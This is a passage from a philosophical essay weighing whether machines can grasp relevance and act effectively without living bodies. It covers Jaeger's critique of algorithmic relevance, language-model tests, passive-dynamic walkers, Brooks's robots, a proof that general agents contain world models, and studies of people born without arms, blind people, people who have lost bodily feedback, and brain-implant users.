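Organisms don't meet the stricter standard either. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a bacterium may swim towards higher concentrations of sugar and find little food there, and that organisms make adequate choices rather than perfect ones. They accept that a program could "superficially mimic" the way organisms pick out what is relevant, but they call the hope of purely algorithmic systems that think and act like people a "pipe dream". To justify that dismissal, they would have to show that the mimicry fails in cases that matter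 for action. That is a prediction about how well programs perform, and the comparison with Gödel doesn't establish it.

The regress has the same weakness as Ryle's argument about thinking before acting. It affects only an agent that settles every question of relevance by inference. The bacterium avoids the regress because it responds to sugar through what Jaeger and colleagues call an "evolved automatism", a mechanism that exists because it worked for the bacterium's ancestors. A program can likewise avoid it by following a fixed rule. The cellar program sends a message when the water rises, without first inferring whether the rise is relevant. Its rule covers very few situations, as does the bacterium's mechanism.

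A blog review, also called *Naturalizing relevance realization*, objects instead that Jaeger and colleagues define computation too narrowly, limiting it to Turing machines and conventional hardware. But it ends by describing life as "hypercomputational", meaning beyond what a Turing machine can do. If that were right, the objection would not show that ordinary computers can tell what is relevant.

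### Are learning systems limited to their programmers' categories?

The claim about categories is true of a planner like STRIPS, which can't allow for the neighbour's broken wrist unless somebody thought to list it. It is much less convincing for systems that learn. In 2012, researchers at Google and Stanford trained a neural network on 10 million unlabelled still images from YouTube videos. One of its artificial neurons came to respond strongly to cats, although nobody had given the network a category for them.

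Jaeger and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say unsupervised learning still takes place within a frame that people provide, if only indirectly, and that an algorithm which switches between several frames just has one larger frame. In a sense they are right, because the programmers chose the images, the network's structure and the training objective. But a frame this loose doesn't determine which categories the network will form, so it is no reason to expect the network to miss what matters. Organisms also start with a frame, since they have inherited senses and a fixed set of genes.

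In the LessWrong forum thread *Thoughts on paper "How Organisms Come to Know the World"*, one commenter gave a similar reply to Roli and colleagues' claim that programs have no internal history to act from. The commenter equated "historicity of internal organization" with memory, and pointed out that a language model has gigabytes of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as well as the text it is currently working on. This reply leaves out the part of the theory about organisms building and repairing themselves, but memory seems to be the part that helps an agent recognise what matters.

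Some roboticists agree that designers can't list every affordance, but draw a different conclusion. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) argues that a robot must therefore learn affordances for itself, as part of its world model. The review presents this as difficult, because the robot receives only raw sensory data and has to learn to divide it into objects and pick out the useful features.

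There is also direct evidence against the claim that only organisms can exploit new affordances. In 2019, OpenAI reported on simulated agents that had learned to play hide-and-seek by trial and error. The hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. Later the seekers discovered that they could move a box while standing on it, and they rode boxes to the shelters. The designers hadn't planned for this. A better example is the evolved robot controller whose circuits relied on the physical peculiarities of one particular chip. An algorithm found those circuits by testing candidates on real hardware, so it could exploit properties that nobody had described.

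The researchers defined success in both cases, by scoring the game and the robot's steering. Jaeger and colleagues hold that nothing can be truly relevant to a system without intrinsic goals, which they think only living things have. Even if they are right, a goal set by someone else can still make some facts useful and others useless. If the goal is to keep the cellar dry, the state of the pump matters regardless of who set that goal.

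### What evolution shows

Jaeger and colleagues say that bacteria acquired their ability to tell food from poison "purely based on endless runs of trial-and-error" over many generations. This counts against the view that a sense of relevance can come only from something that already has one. Variation and selection produced a mechanism that responds to what matters to bacteria, without any prior knowledge of what that was. Programmers have used variation and selection on computers for decades.

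They would reply that a programmer fixes the possible variants and the measure of success, while natural evolution keeps creating possibilities that nobody could have specified. Artificial evolution has produced nothing like the continuing novelty of life on Earth. But whether an agent needs that kind of novelty depends on its task, and keeping a cellar dry doesn't require it.

Evolution does support a more modest version of their view, because every known sense of relevance began with living things, including that of language models, which learn from text that people wrote. Someone explaining how to deal with a burst pipe will mention the valve that shuts off the water and leave out the colour of the walls. A model that learns to predict such explanations can pick up much of the writer's judgement about what matters. The model may therefore owe its sense of relevance to living beings without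 being alive. Its judgement will be least reliable where people never wrote down what mattered, perhaps because it was too obvious to mention.

### Two tests with language models

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) turns the relevance problem into a written test. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, including a broken-down car, flowers in bloom, train delays and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model must identify which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, then choose a route. The test then adds that there is construction on the way, that the path near the café is closed, and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards.

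Oka gave the test to 12 models, one of them in two versions, and ran it five times on each. Answers could earn up to 60 points for qualities such as selecting relevant information, adapting to changes and explaining clearly. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The open models all had fewer than four billion parameters. The best of them averaged 28, and one scored zero every time. Even GPT-4o was inconsistent about whether to ignore flashing windows in a distant building.

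The scores are weak evidence about the quality of the answers. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, although Oka replaced the models' names with numbers. No people took the test for comparison. Oka wrote a new scenario, so the models can't simply have recalled the answer to Dennett's puzzle, but Oka didn't check whether the training data contained similar exercises.

Oka's second test, on grounding, described an imaginary object called a "kluben" as warm, soft, elastic and light-absorbing. The models had to invent a story about it, imagine its emotions and explain how its properties fit together. Most models scored higher on this than on the city test, and o3 averaged 56.6. But the marking rewarded originality and style, and a model could do well without connecting any word to a real object.

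The larger limitation of the city test is that someone has already done part of the model's task by reducing a whole city to ten facts and asking the model to sort them. Dennett's first robot, by contrast, failed because nothing prompted it to consider the bomb.

In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, in which the program has to find what matters in a large collection of documents. They base their method, R3Con, on the theory of relevance that John Vervaeke, one of Jaeger's co-authors, published with colleagues in 2012. They take from it the idea that relevance depends on the task and changes as the agent learns more.

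R3Con works in three stages:

1. A language model summarises what each document contributes to the question. In a second round, it does so again with the summaries of all the other documents in front of it. It doesn't see its earlier summary of the same document, which might mislead it.
2. The model chooses a structure that suits the question, such as a table or a graph, and fills it in from the original documents.
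3. A coding agent, which can write and run programs, works out the answer from the summaries and the structured data.

Their running example is the question of whom Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. Bram Stoker's novel consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings whose writers often don't understand what they have seen. In one passage, a ship's captain plans to tie his hands to the wheel. In another, a newspaper reports an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm. Neither passage identifies the captain as a victim, but a reader of both can work out that he was one.

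All nine rival methods failed on this question, and Theologitis and colleagues traced some of the failures to what the methods had kept or discarded. One summarised the book before it received the question, and the summary left out the names of the dead sailors. Another discarded the captain's plan, which became important only in light of the newspaper report. A third processed the documents in order and no longer retained the sailors' deaths when it reached the evidence that Dracula was on board. R3Con identified all 13 victims. The failures are more striking because *Dracula* is a famous book that was almost certainly in the models' training data.

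The main results come from two benchmarks of questions about large document collections, CorpusQA and Loong. Another language model judged the answers.

| Method | Correct on CorpusQA | Correct on Loong |
|---|---|---|
| R3Con | 70.6% | 37.4% |
| R3Con without the second stage (structuring) | 63.2% | 33.0% |
| R3Con without the first stage (extracting relevance) | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| Best of the nine rivals on each benchmark | 50.8% | 29.0% |

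Removing the search for relevant material reduced performance the most. On the Loong benchmark, R3Con outperformed the best rival by 2.5 percentage points on tasks that required finding a single piece of evidence, and by 8.9 points on tasks that required connecting a chain of evidence. This fits the explanation that the rivals often failed because they failed to keep track of the relevant material.

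The special method mattered less with a stronger model. R3Con and most of the methods it was compared with used a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Theologitis and colleagues also gave the CorpusQA documents to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on the larger Claude Sonnet 5. With no built-in theory of relevance, it got 70% right, almost the same as R3Con, but it cost $1,625 compared with R3Con's $439.

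Jaeger and colleagues could fairly say that both benchmarks are small worlds, because people chose the questions and the documents. But R3Con updates what it treats as relevant as it gathers more information, so relevance isn't beyond algorithms just because it shifts with context. The program does this without a body or a life to protect. It is far from reliable, since it still gets more than 60% of the Loong questions wrong.

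Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), a podcast episode from July, describes organisms as differing from AI in their ability to judge which problems are worth solving. Neither test measures this ability. A better test would give an agent a broad goal, such as keeping a building safe for a year, and leave it to discover the bomb on the wagon.

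## What does the body contribute to skilled action, and can it be replaced?

Once Dennett's robot has noticed the bomb on the wagon, it still has to get the battery out of the room. Advocates of embodied cognition argue that in physical tasks, the body does much of what people usually credit to the brain. Their best examples are a steam engine part, a walking toy, a baseball player and some robots built at MIT in the 1980s. In each case the physical set-up has a specific function, such as saving energy or gathering information, so we can ask what else could perform that function and what it would require.

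### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the Watt governor famous in cognitive science in 1995. He compared it with a computer that does the same job in steps, measuring the speed, calculating a correction, adjusting the valve and starting again. In the governor, the engine's speed moves the arms that carry the spinning weights, the arms move the valve and the valve changes the speed, all at the same time. Van Gelder suggested that thinking might work like this, and denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed.

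The philosopher William Bechtel disputed this last claim in 1998. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a psychology blog post by a long-time supporter of van Gelder's argument, concedes that the criticism is partly persuasive. Baltieri (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, describes the governor in the language of Bayesian inference, though, as the title suggests, this description may reveal more about the observer than about the device. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, thinks the debate relies too heavily on intuitions about one simple machine. He proposes the MONIAC, a computer that calculates with flowing water, as a better model for embodied thought.

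Whether or not the governor represents anything, it saves computation and reacts without having to calculate first. Electronic governors can replace it cheaply, and they can also restore the engine's original speed after the load changes. Suppose a mechanical governor holds the valve half open at 100 revolutions per minute, and opens it by another 5 percentage points for each revolution per minute lost. If a heavier load needs the valve 60% open, the engine will settle at 98, because at 100 the arms would bring the valve back to 50%. An electronic governor can keep opening the valve until the speed returns to 100.

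The governor shows that a physical mechanism can work without explicit calculation. But it is made of a few pieces of iron, so it doesn't show that such a mechanism has to be alive or shaped like a person.

### Machines that walk downhill

In the late 1980s the aeronautical engineer Tad McGeer built a machine that walked down a gentle slope with no motor, sensors or computer. A free leg swings forward like a pendulum while the body tips over the other leg, and the knees and curved feet give these movements the right timing. The machine loses some energy each time a foot hits the ground and regains it by moving downhill. McGeer's machine had four legs, in two pairs, to stop it falling sideways. *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) describes the first such walker with knees and only two legs.

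On level ground, a walker needs another source of energy. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots that add a little power to the downhill design. In the one from Cornell University, a small motor winds a spring in the ankle between steps. When a switch under one foot detects that the foot is about to land, the robot releases the spring in the other ankle to push off. The hip swings freely, and the control program is 68 lines of code.

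Engineers compare walkers by their cost of transport, the energy used divided by the product of weight and distance. The Cornell robot weighs about 125 newtons and uses 11 watts to walk at 0.44 metres per second, so its cost of transport is 11 / (125 × 0.44), or 0.2. In *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys*, Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2004) used battery capacity, weight and speed to estimate the cost of transport for Asimo, a Honda humanoid whose motors control every joint at all times.

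| Walker | Cost counting all energy used | Cost counting only mechanical work |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Asimo | 3.2 | about 1.6 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | not given |

On these figures, Asimo used 16 times as much energy as a person, although Scientific American put the ratio at about 10. The comparison makes the Cornell robot look better than it was. It could only walk forwards, it fell on uneven ground, and a part broke about once a day. Even at its best, it succeeded on about 30% of attempts. Asimo could turn, climb stairs and avoid obstacles. Honda had also designed Asimo's gait for stability and smoothness, with little regard for energy, so some of the gap is due to the engineers' priorities.

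The other two robots had the same kind of body as the Cornell one but were much less energy-efficient overall. The Delft robot wasted most of its energy reducing the pressure of its gas supply, and the MIT robot carried a powerful computer on a light frame. The MIT robot's body did help it learn quickly. It could walk down a ramp before its controller had learned anything, so it learned to walk on flat ground by trial and error in about 20 minutes.

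Software can't replace the energy savings of a well-proportioned leg, because a program can't make a leg lighter or give it a spring. Other hardware can replace them, as in these robots, and hardware that looks nothing like a leg often saves more energy. By the 2004 figures, the mechanical cost of transport is about 0.01 for a cyclist and 0.003 for a freight train, but both depend on an existing road or track.

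### Catching a fly ball

A baseball outfielder has only a few seconds to reach where a high ball will land. He could estimate the ball's speed and direction, work out its path and run to the end of it. A simpler method is to watch the ball and run so that its image rises at a steady rate.

Suppose a ball flies straight towards the fielder, stays in the air for time T and covers the ground at speed v. If we ignore air resistance and the fielder's height, the ball's height at time t is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t). For a fielder who is already standing there, the tangent of the angle at which he looks up is height divided by distance, or

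tan α = gt / 2v,

which grows at a constant rate. From anywhere else along the line it speeds up or slows down. For example, here is tan α for a ball that lands 80 metres away after four seconds.

| Where the fielder stands | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds | What he should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m from the batter | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.47 | Run back |
| 80 m | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 | Stay |
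| 90 m | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.49 | Run forward |

The rule also works in wind and with spin, as long as the fielder can run fast enough. If he keeps tan α rising steadily, it is still positive and finite when the ball comes down to his eye level. The ball's height above his eyes is then zero, so its horizontal distance from him must also be zero, which means the ball has reached him. For a ball hit to one side, he needs a second rule that keeps its sideways motion steady.

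Experiments support this account. In 2009, researchers asked experienced ball players to catch virtual balls whose paths sometimes changed in mid-flight. The players ran as the steady-image rule predicts, not as they would if they had worked out the landing point in advance.

Running saves the fielder some computation, but it mostly gives him information. As he runs, he can judge whether the ball's image is speeding up, which is easier than calculating where the ball will land. A wheeled robot with a camera could follow the same rule. Several fixed cameras and a computer can instead track the ball and predict its landing point, but this takes careful calibration and a decent model of air resistance. A program that could only send emails would be too slow to steer anyone to the ball, but it could hire an outfielder in advance.

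### Brooks and the world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made this sort of trick a design principle. Earlier robots built an internal description of their surroundings, used it to plan, and then moved, which could take a long time. In a 1991 article he argued that for simple intelligence such descriptions get in the way, and it is better to "use the world as its own model". He built his robots from layers that all ran at once, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly.

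One of them, Herbert, wandered around the laboratory's offices collecting empty drink cans. The part that found cans steered the robot until it faced one and then stopped it. This part sent no signal to the arm, which started searching whenever the wheels were still. The hand closed whenever something came between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, Herbert took it and carried on, because it stored no expected location for the can that would have needed correcting.

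Herbert saved computation and memory, and its information was never out of date. Software can get the same benefit without a body. A program that checks the bank balance before each payment uses the world as its model, while one that keeps its own running total may be wrong. But this method only works for facts that an agent can check when it needs them. Before people released cane toads in Queensland, they couldn't check what the toads would do there. Herbert also couldn't have predicted how many cans there would be on Friday, or planned a route to avoid a meeting.

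### When is a body more than a saving?

In each of these cases, the body makes an action faster, easier to learn or less demanding of energy, but none involves something that only a human body can do. Still, a large enough saving can decide whether an action is possible. Asimo's makers said that it could walk for half an hour on one battery. If it had used as little energy per kilogram and metre as the Cornell robot, at its own weight and speed, the battery would have lasted about eight hours. A rescue robot that could walk for only half an hour might not reach the people it was meant to save.

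An action is impossible for an agent when none of its effectors can do it in time. If a pipe bursts at night in an empty house, the cellar program may determine that the valve should be closed but have no way to close it. A motorised valve or a neighbour with a key would solve the problem, but either has to be arranged beforehand, and the neighbour has to be awake and willing. An agent that acts through other people faces delays, expense and dependence on their cooperation, which together are often a bigger handicap than lacking springy legs.

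Some goals, such as running a marathon or giving blood, require a human body by definition. A machine can't achieve these, but they have little to do with whether it could be dangerous.

### A proof that general agents contain world models

The governor, the walker, the fielder and Herbert each do only one thing. The fielder's rule gets him to the ball, but he can't use it to predict whether the ball will clear the fence. Brooks's slogan makes a stronger claim if it means that an agent could pursue many different goals without a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is impossible under certain assumptions.

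The assumed world has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can always see the true state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. Each goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals it contains.

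The agent must be competent, meaning its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance (a regret bound). If δ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside, except that it always makes the same choice in the same situation.

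Their proof shows how to extract the world's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a reset button restarts a stalled pump with probability 0.7. The agent's behaviour takes account of this probability, but an outsider doesn't know it. The outsider gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways, both of which involve pressing the button ten times, with the pump stalled again before each press. In the "low" option, the pump must restart at most r times, and in the "high" option, more than r times. The agent has to commit to one option with its first action, for instance by turning a dial left for low or right for high.

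| r | Chance of achieving "low" | Chance of achieving "high" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | High |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | High |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Low |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Low |

A perfect agent switches from high to low when r goes from 6 to 7. It would switch there only if the button's success rate were between about 0.65 and 0.74, so the outsider now knows the approximate rate. With 100 presses, the switch would come at 70, which would narrow the range to between about 0.694 and 0.704. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of how the world responds to actions.

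An imperfect agent may make the wrong choice when the two options are almost equally likely to succeed, which blurs the switching point. But the blur becomes small compared with the number of presses as that number grows. If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.7, this gives the following limits.

| Depth of goals (n) | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
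|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

So even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it achieves a tenth of what is possible on very long goals. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an outcome has probability 0.01, n is 100 and δ is 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so an agent could meet the standard and know almost nothing about a rare disaster.

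Real agents seldom meet such a bound on every goal, so Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Although every agent failed completely on some goals, a simplified version of the extraction method still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, and the error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. This world is tiny, but the result suggests that the theorem doesn't depend on the agent being good at everything.

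### What the theorem leaves open

The proof shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent consults a model or has anything like a map inside it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that "world model" has no settled meaning and that some researchers count a policy as containing one implicitly. A follower of Brooks could accept the theorem and say that Brooks's robots were only meant to lack explicit models.

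Short-sighted agents don't need even an implicit model. Richens and colleagues also prove that if every goal has to be achieved right after the first action, nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from an agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is. A narrow agent like the governor doesn't need a model either, because it never has to choose between goals. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Richens and colleagues reply that, under the older theorem, a device would qualify as a model even if it did the same thing in every state.

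It is unrealistic to assume that the agent sees everything, or that it never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, provided that δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between "low" and "high" would always do at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough to recover the probabilities from an agent that doesn't randomise.

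The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals concern the true state of the world, whether or not the agent can see it, and have no deadline. After its first choice, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until it has happened to try the button often enough, and it may succeed without ever finding out. As Cifuentes points out, the result fails if the goals concern only what the agent can observe, and it might fail if speed mattered. Most real goals have deadlines, so the theorem is of little use for an agent with poor sensors.

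The theorem also concerns only new goals in one unchanging world, whereas effective action requires success in varied circumstances. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had already shown in 2024 that an agent which adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it.

These results partly restore the premise that effective action requires certain computations. A fixed rule or a well-made leg can replace prediction in a single task, but an agent that handles many long tasks must contain the information that prediction would use. The proofs don't require the agent to have a body. Getting that information can still be hard, and Richens and colleagues stress that becoming a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

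### Are today's "embodied" robots embodied?

Many robotics researchers now use the label "embodied AI" for robots controlled by large language and vision models. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, argue that the robots of this kind built between 2022 and 2024 are only "weakly embodied", because they hardly use their bodies in the way Brooks and his successors had in mind. If so, these robots are a poor test of whether a body improves a machine's abilities.

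Their checklist for judging the robots includes whether the body makes control easier, as the walkers' legs do, and whether the shape of the sensors makes perception easier. In a housefly's eye, for example, the facets are packed more densely towards the front. When a fly moves forward, things at its side sweep across its view faster than things ahead. The uneven spacing compensates for this, so the same simple motion detector works everywhere in the eye. Most of the robots have ordinary cameras and a two-fingered gripper. Their models issue commands only three to ten times a second, such as where to put the gripper and whether to close it. They don't handle the joints and forces involved, which is why one model can control several different robots.

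Hoffmann and Patni also object to training robots on recordings of people operating them by remote control. They compare this to a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in an apparatus. One kitten walked around, and its movements pulled another kitten along in a trolley, so that both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that had walked could later guide their paws by sight or avoid a visual cliff. Hoffmann and Patni concede that the robot has an advantage over the passive kitten, since the recordings can include the motor commands, but the robot still can't try an action of its own and see what happens.

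The experiment is good evidence that kittens have to control their own movements to learn this skill. What the active kitten saw depended on what it did, and the same can be true of a robot or an agent in a simulator. Hoffmann and Patni themselves regard robots that learn by trial and error, often largely in simulation, as much more embodied than the ones they criticise.

Because these robots hardly use their bodies, poor performance wouldn't show that bodies are useless. But whatever the robots do achieve, they achieve without most of what embodiment theorists say a body provides. Hoffmann and Patni say that designing brains and bodies together will be necessary for "optimal performance", but action can be effective even when it falls well short of optimal.

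They suggest one way forward that would also fit the views of both Brooks and Richens. A large model could send simple commands, such as a walking speed and direction, to fast local controllers that control the legs, much as an animal's brain works with its spinal cord. The large model would need a general model of the world because it has to pursue many goals, but the local controllers' tasks are narrow enough not to require one.

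## What do people who lack limbs, sight or bodily feedback show?

If an ability requires some feature of the body, people who lack that feature should lack the ability too. Human bodies vary enough to test this. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) points out that an ability might require a feature, benefit from it without requiring it, or not use it at all. Finding people who have the ability without the feature rules out only the first possibility.

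### Recognising hand actions without arms

When people watch someone move, their brains activate the commands they would use to make the same movement. Some neuroscientists think this covert imitation, called motor simulation, is how people understand what others are doing. If so, someone who has never had arms should find it hard to understand what other people do with theirs.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested whether perceiving and interpreting actions requires motor simulation. They ran eight experiments on five people born with missing or severely shortened arms. Despite some variability, these participants perceived, predicted and remembered arm actions as efficiently as people with typical arms. Both groups also saw a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, except when the position ahead would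 have been awkward for a real arm. Researchers had taken this bias as a sign of motor simulation.

Seven years later, Vannuscorps and Caramazza partly changed their view in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023). They added three people and compared all eight with 27 controls of similar age. In one test, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing the guitar, in clips that grew longer step by step until the participant recognised the action. The eight did at least as well as the controls, needing a median of 4.3 steps compared with 4.7.

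In another test, participants saw only 12 moving dots that marked an actor's head and joints. The eighth person, who also lacked legs, did worse than the controls on both kinds of action. The table gives the median scores of the others.

| Group | Arm actions recognised (out of 20) | Other actions recognised (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without typical arms | 10 | 18 |
| 27 controls | 14 | 17 |

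When an actor mimed the same arm actions in ordinary video, both groups recognised almost all of them. Vannuscorps and Caramazza conclude that people can usually recognise actions by sight alone, but that motor simulation helps when the image is poor. In 2016 they had thought sight was enough even for the dots, because two of the first five participants did well with them.

The eight participants were not equally good test cases. Only three had no trace of either arm, and one had working hands a few centimetres below her shoulders, so she may well have been able to imitate some of the hand movements she saw.

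Studies of a simpler task have had conflicting results. Participants judge whether a pictured hand is a left or a right one, and they usually take longer if the hand is in a position that would be hard to adopt. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes D.C., a man born without arms, who was as fast and accurate as the controls and was slowed by the same awkward positions. But Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, found that people born without one hand made more errors than two-handed people or amputees. This suggests that having once had a hand affects performance.

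An even smaller study, *Hand movement observation by individuals born without hands* (Funk, Shiffrar and Brugger, 2005), compared two people born without arms with six controls. One of the two felt phantom arms, and this affected how that person saw arm movements.

Having arms therefore seems to help people recognise arm actions but doesn't seem necessary. The difficulty for people without arms also seems manageable in practice, since someone who can't make out a gesture can often move closer or ask what it meant.

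### What blind people know about colour and appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought that a person born blind could learn that marigolds are yellow and still mistake yellow for a texture. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. The groups also gave similar reasons and made similar inferences about objects they had never heard of.

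In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours served a purpose for only one object in each pair.

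Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to objects whose colour had a purpose, and by about the same amount. A blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention, while a sighted participant said only that the ones at home were colourful.

The blind participants agreed with the sighted participants less than the sighted participants agreed with each other. Hauptman and colleagues compared each person's answers with the average answers of 40 of the sighted participants, using a correlation that would be 1 if both ranked the objects in the same order. It averaged 0.59 for the blind participants and 0.72 for the other 19 sighted participants. The gap was wider for the difference within each pair, such as how many more colours the fairy-tale book had than the manual. On that measure, the correlation was 0.86 between the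 two sighted groups' averages and 0.51 between the blind and sighted averages.

Blind people seem to know less than sighted people about the appearance of animals. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 blind adults and two groups of sighted adults to order animals by size and sort them by shape, texture and colour. The groups largely agreed about everything except colour. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, we would expect them to know colour well, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words. The blind participants seemed instead to work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

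*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that in the animal study, blind and sighted participants both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups.

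Blind people therefore know a great deal about how things look, especially when things look that way for a reason, and less about visual facts they can't work out. Not knowing such a fact is usually a small problem for someone trying to get something done, because they can ask a sighted person, but it is more dangerous to have it wrong without realising.

### Moving without touch or a sense of position

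After a viral infection at age 19, a man known as I.W. lost his sense of touch and limb position from the neck down. He could still feel pain and temperature, and the nerves that carry commands to his muscles still worked. But at first he couldn't make any controlled movement.

According to *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man*, a man without bodily feedback taught himself to move again over several years by watching his limbs and thinking about what they were doing. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* reports that he has to plan every movement and concentrate even to sit. A head cold can force him to go to bed, because he is unable to move when he can't think.

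*The Effect of Chronic Deafferentation on Mental Imagery* (ter Horst, Cole and colleagues, 2012) compared I.W. with controls on a task that involved mentally rotating objects. People can do such tasks by imagining either how something would look or how a movement would feel. I.W. was better than the controls at imagining how things would look, but worse at imagining how movements would feel. He seems to have found another way to control his body rather than recovering the old one.

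Other patients have recovered less. G.L. suffered a similar loss at 31, but hers extends to her mouth and includes the neck muscles, which I.W. can still feel. *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* reports that she never walked unaided again, and gave up trying because it was so demanding. *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* describes G.O., whom researchers studied in 1982. He could tap his fingers and trace shapes while he watched his hand, but could keep this up for only about 30 seconds without looking. His hands were "relatively useless to him in daily life".

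These cases confirm how important feedback is, but the information can come through a different sense. Sight replaces I.W.'s missing signals well enough for him to walk, though he has to concentrate on movements that other people make without thinking. In Dreyfus's terms, he has to act like a permanent beginner, yet he still achieves his goals. A robot wouldn't face quite the same difficulty, because a sensor in each joint can continuously measure the joint's position. Touch is harder to replace, because people feel pressure and slipping over the whole surface of the hand.

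### Acting through a brain implant

In people with paralysis, the brain can form commands that never reach the muscles. An implant can record the brain signals that occur when someone tries to move or speak, and a computer can translate them into text or the movements of a cursor or robot arm.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with paralysis who used an implant at home to speak and control a computer. He used it for thousands of hours over about two years, without researchers there to operate it, and kept a full-time job. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* (2025) tested a less invasive device, which sits inside a blood vessel, in five people with paralysis. A year after implantation, the signals still differed between attempted movement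 and rest.

Another trial, at the University of Pittsburgh, included two men who had injured their spinal cords at about 16 and 18 and received implants at 28. *Distinct Neural Modes Carry Information About Attempted Grasp Timing and Force* (2026) used recordings made four years after implantation in one man and eight to nine years after in the other. Their brain signals still carried information about when they were trying to grasp something and how hard.

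Implants can also send information back to the brain. The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a paralysed man who controlled a robot arm while electrical stimulation of his brain gave him a sense of touch. In a 2021 study by the Pittsburgh group, this kind of feedback cut one man's median time to pick up and move an object from about 21 seconds to about 10.

These trials have few participants and usually no comparison group, but a single success is enough to show that a person can act without using their own limbs. They can act through a loudspeaker, a cursor or a metal arm instead. However, all these people had used ordinary bodies before they became paralysed, and the implants rely on what their brains learned then. The two men in Pittsburgh, for instance, control the device by trying to move hands they had used for at least 16 years.

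### Do bodily feelings guide good decisions?

Damasio proposed that the body also helps people choose, an idea called the somatic marker hypothesis. His patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain above the eye sockets, and could reason but made bad decisions. One patient, E.V.R., whose damage followed a brain tumour, still did well on tests of memory, attention and social knowledge, but in daily life he chose unsuitable friends and business partners and couldn't plan ahead.

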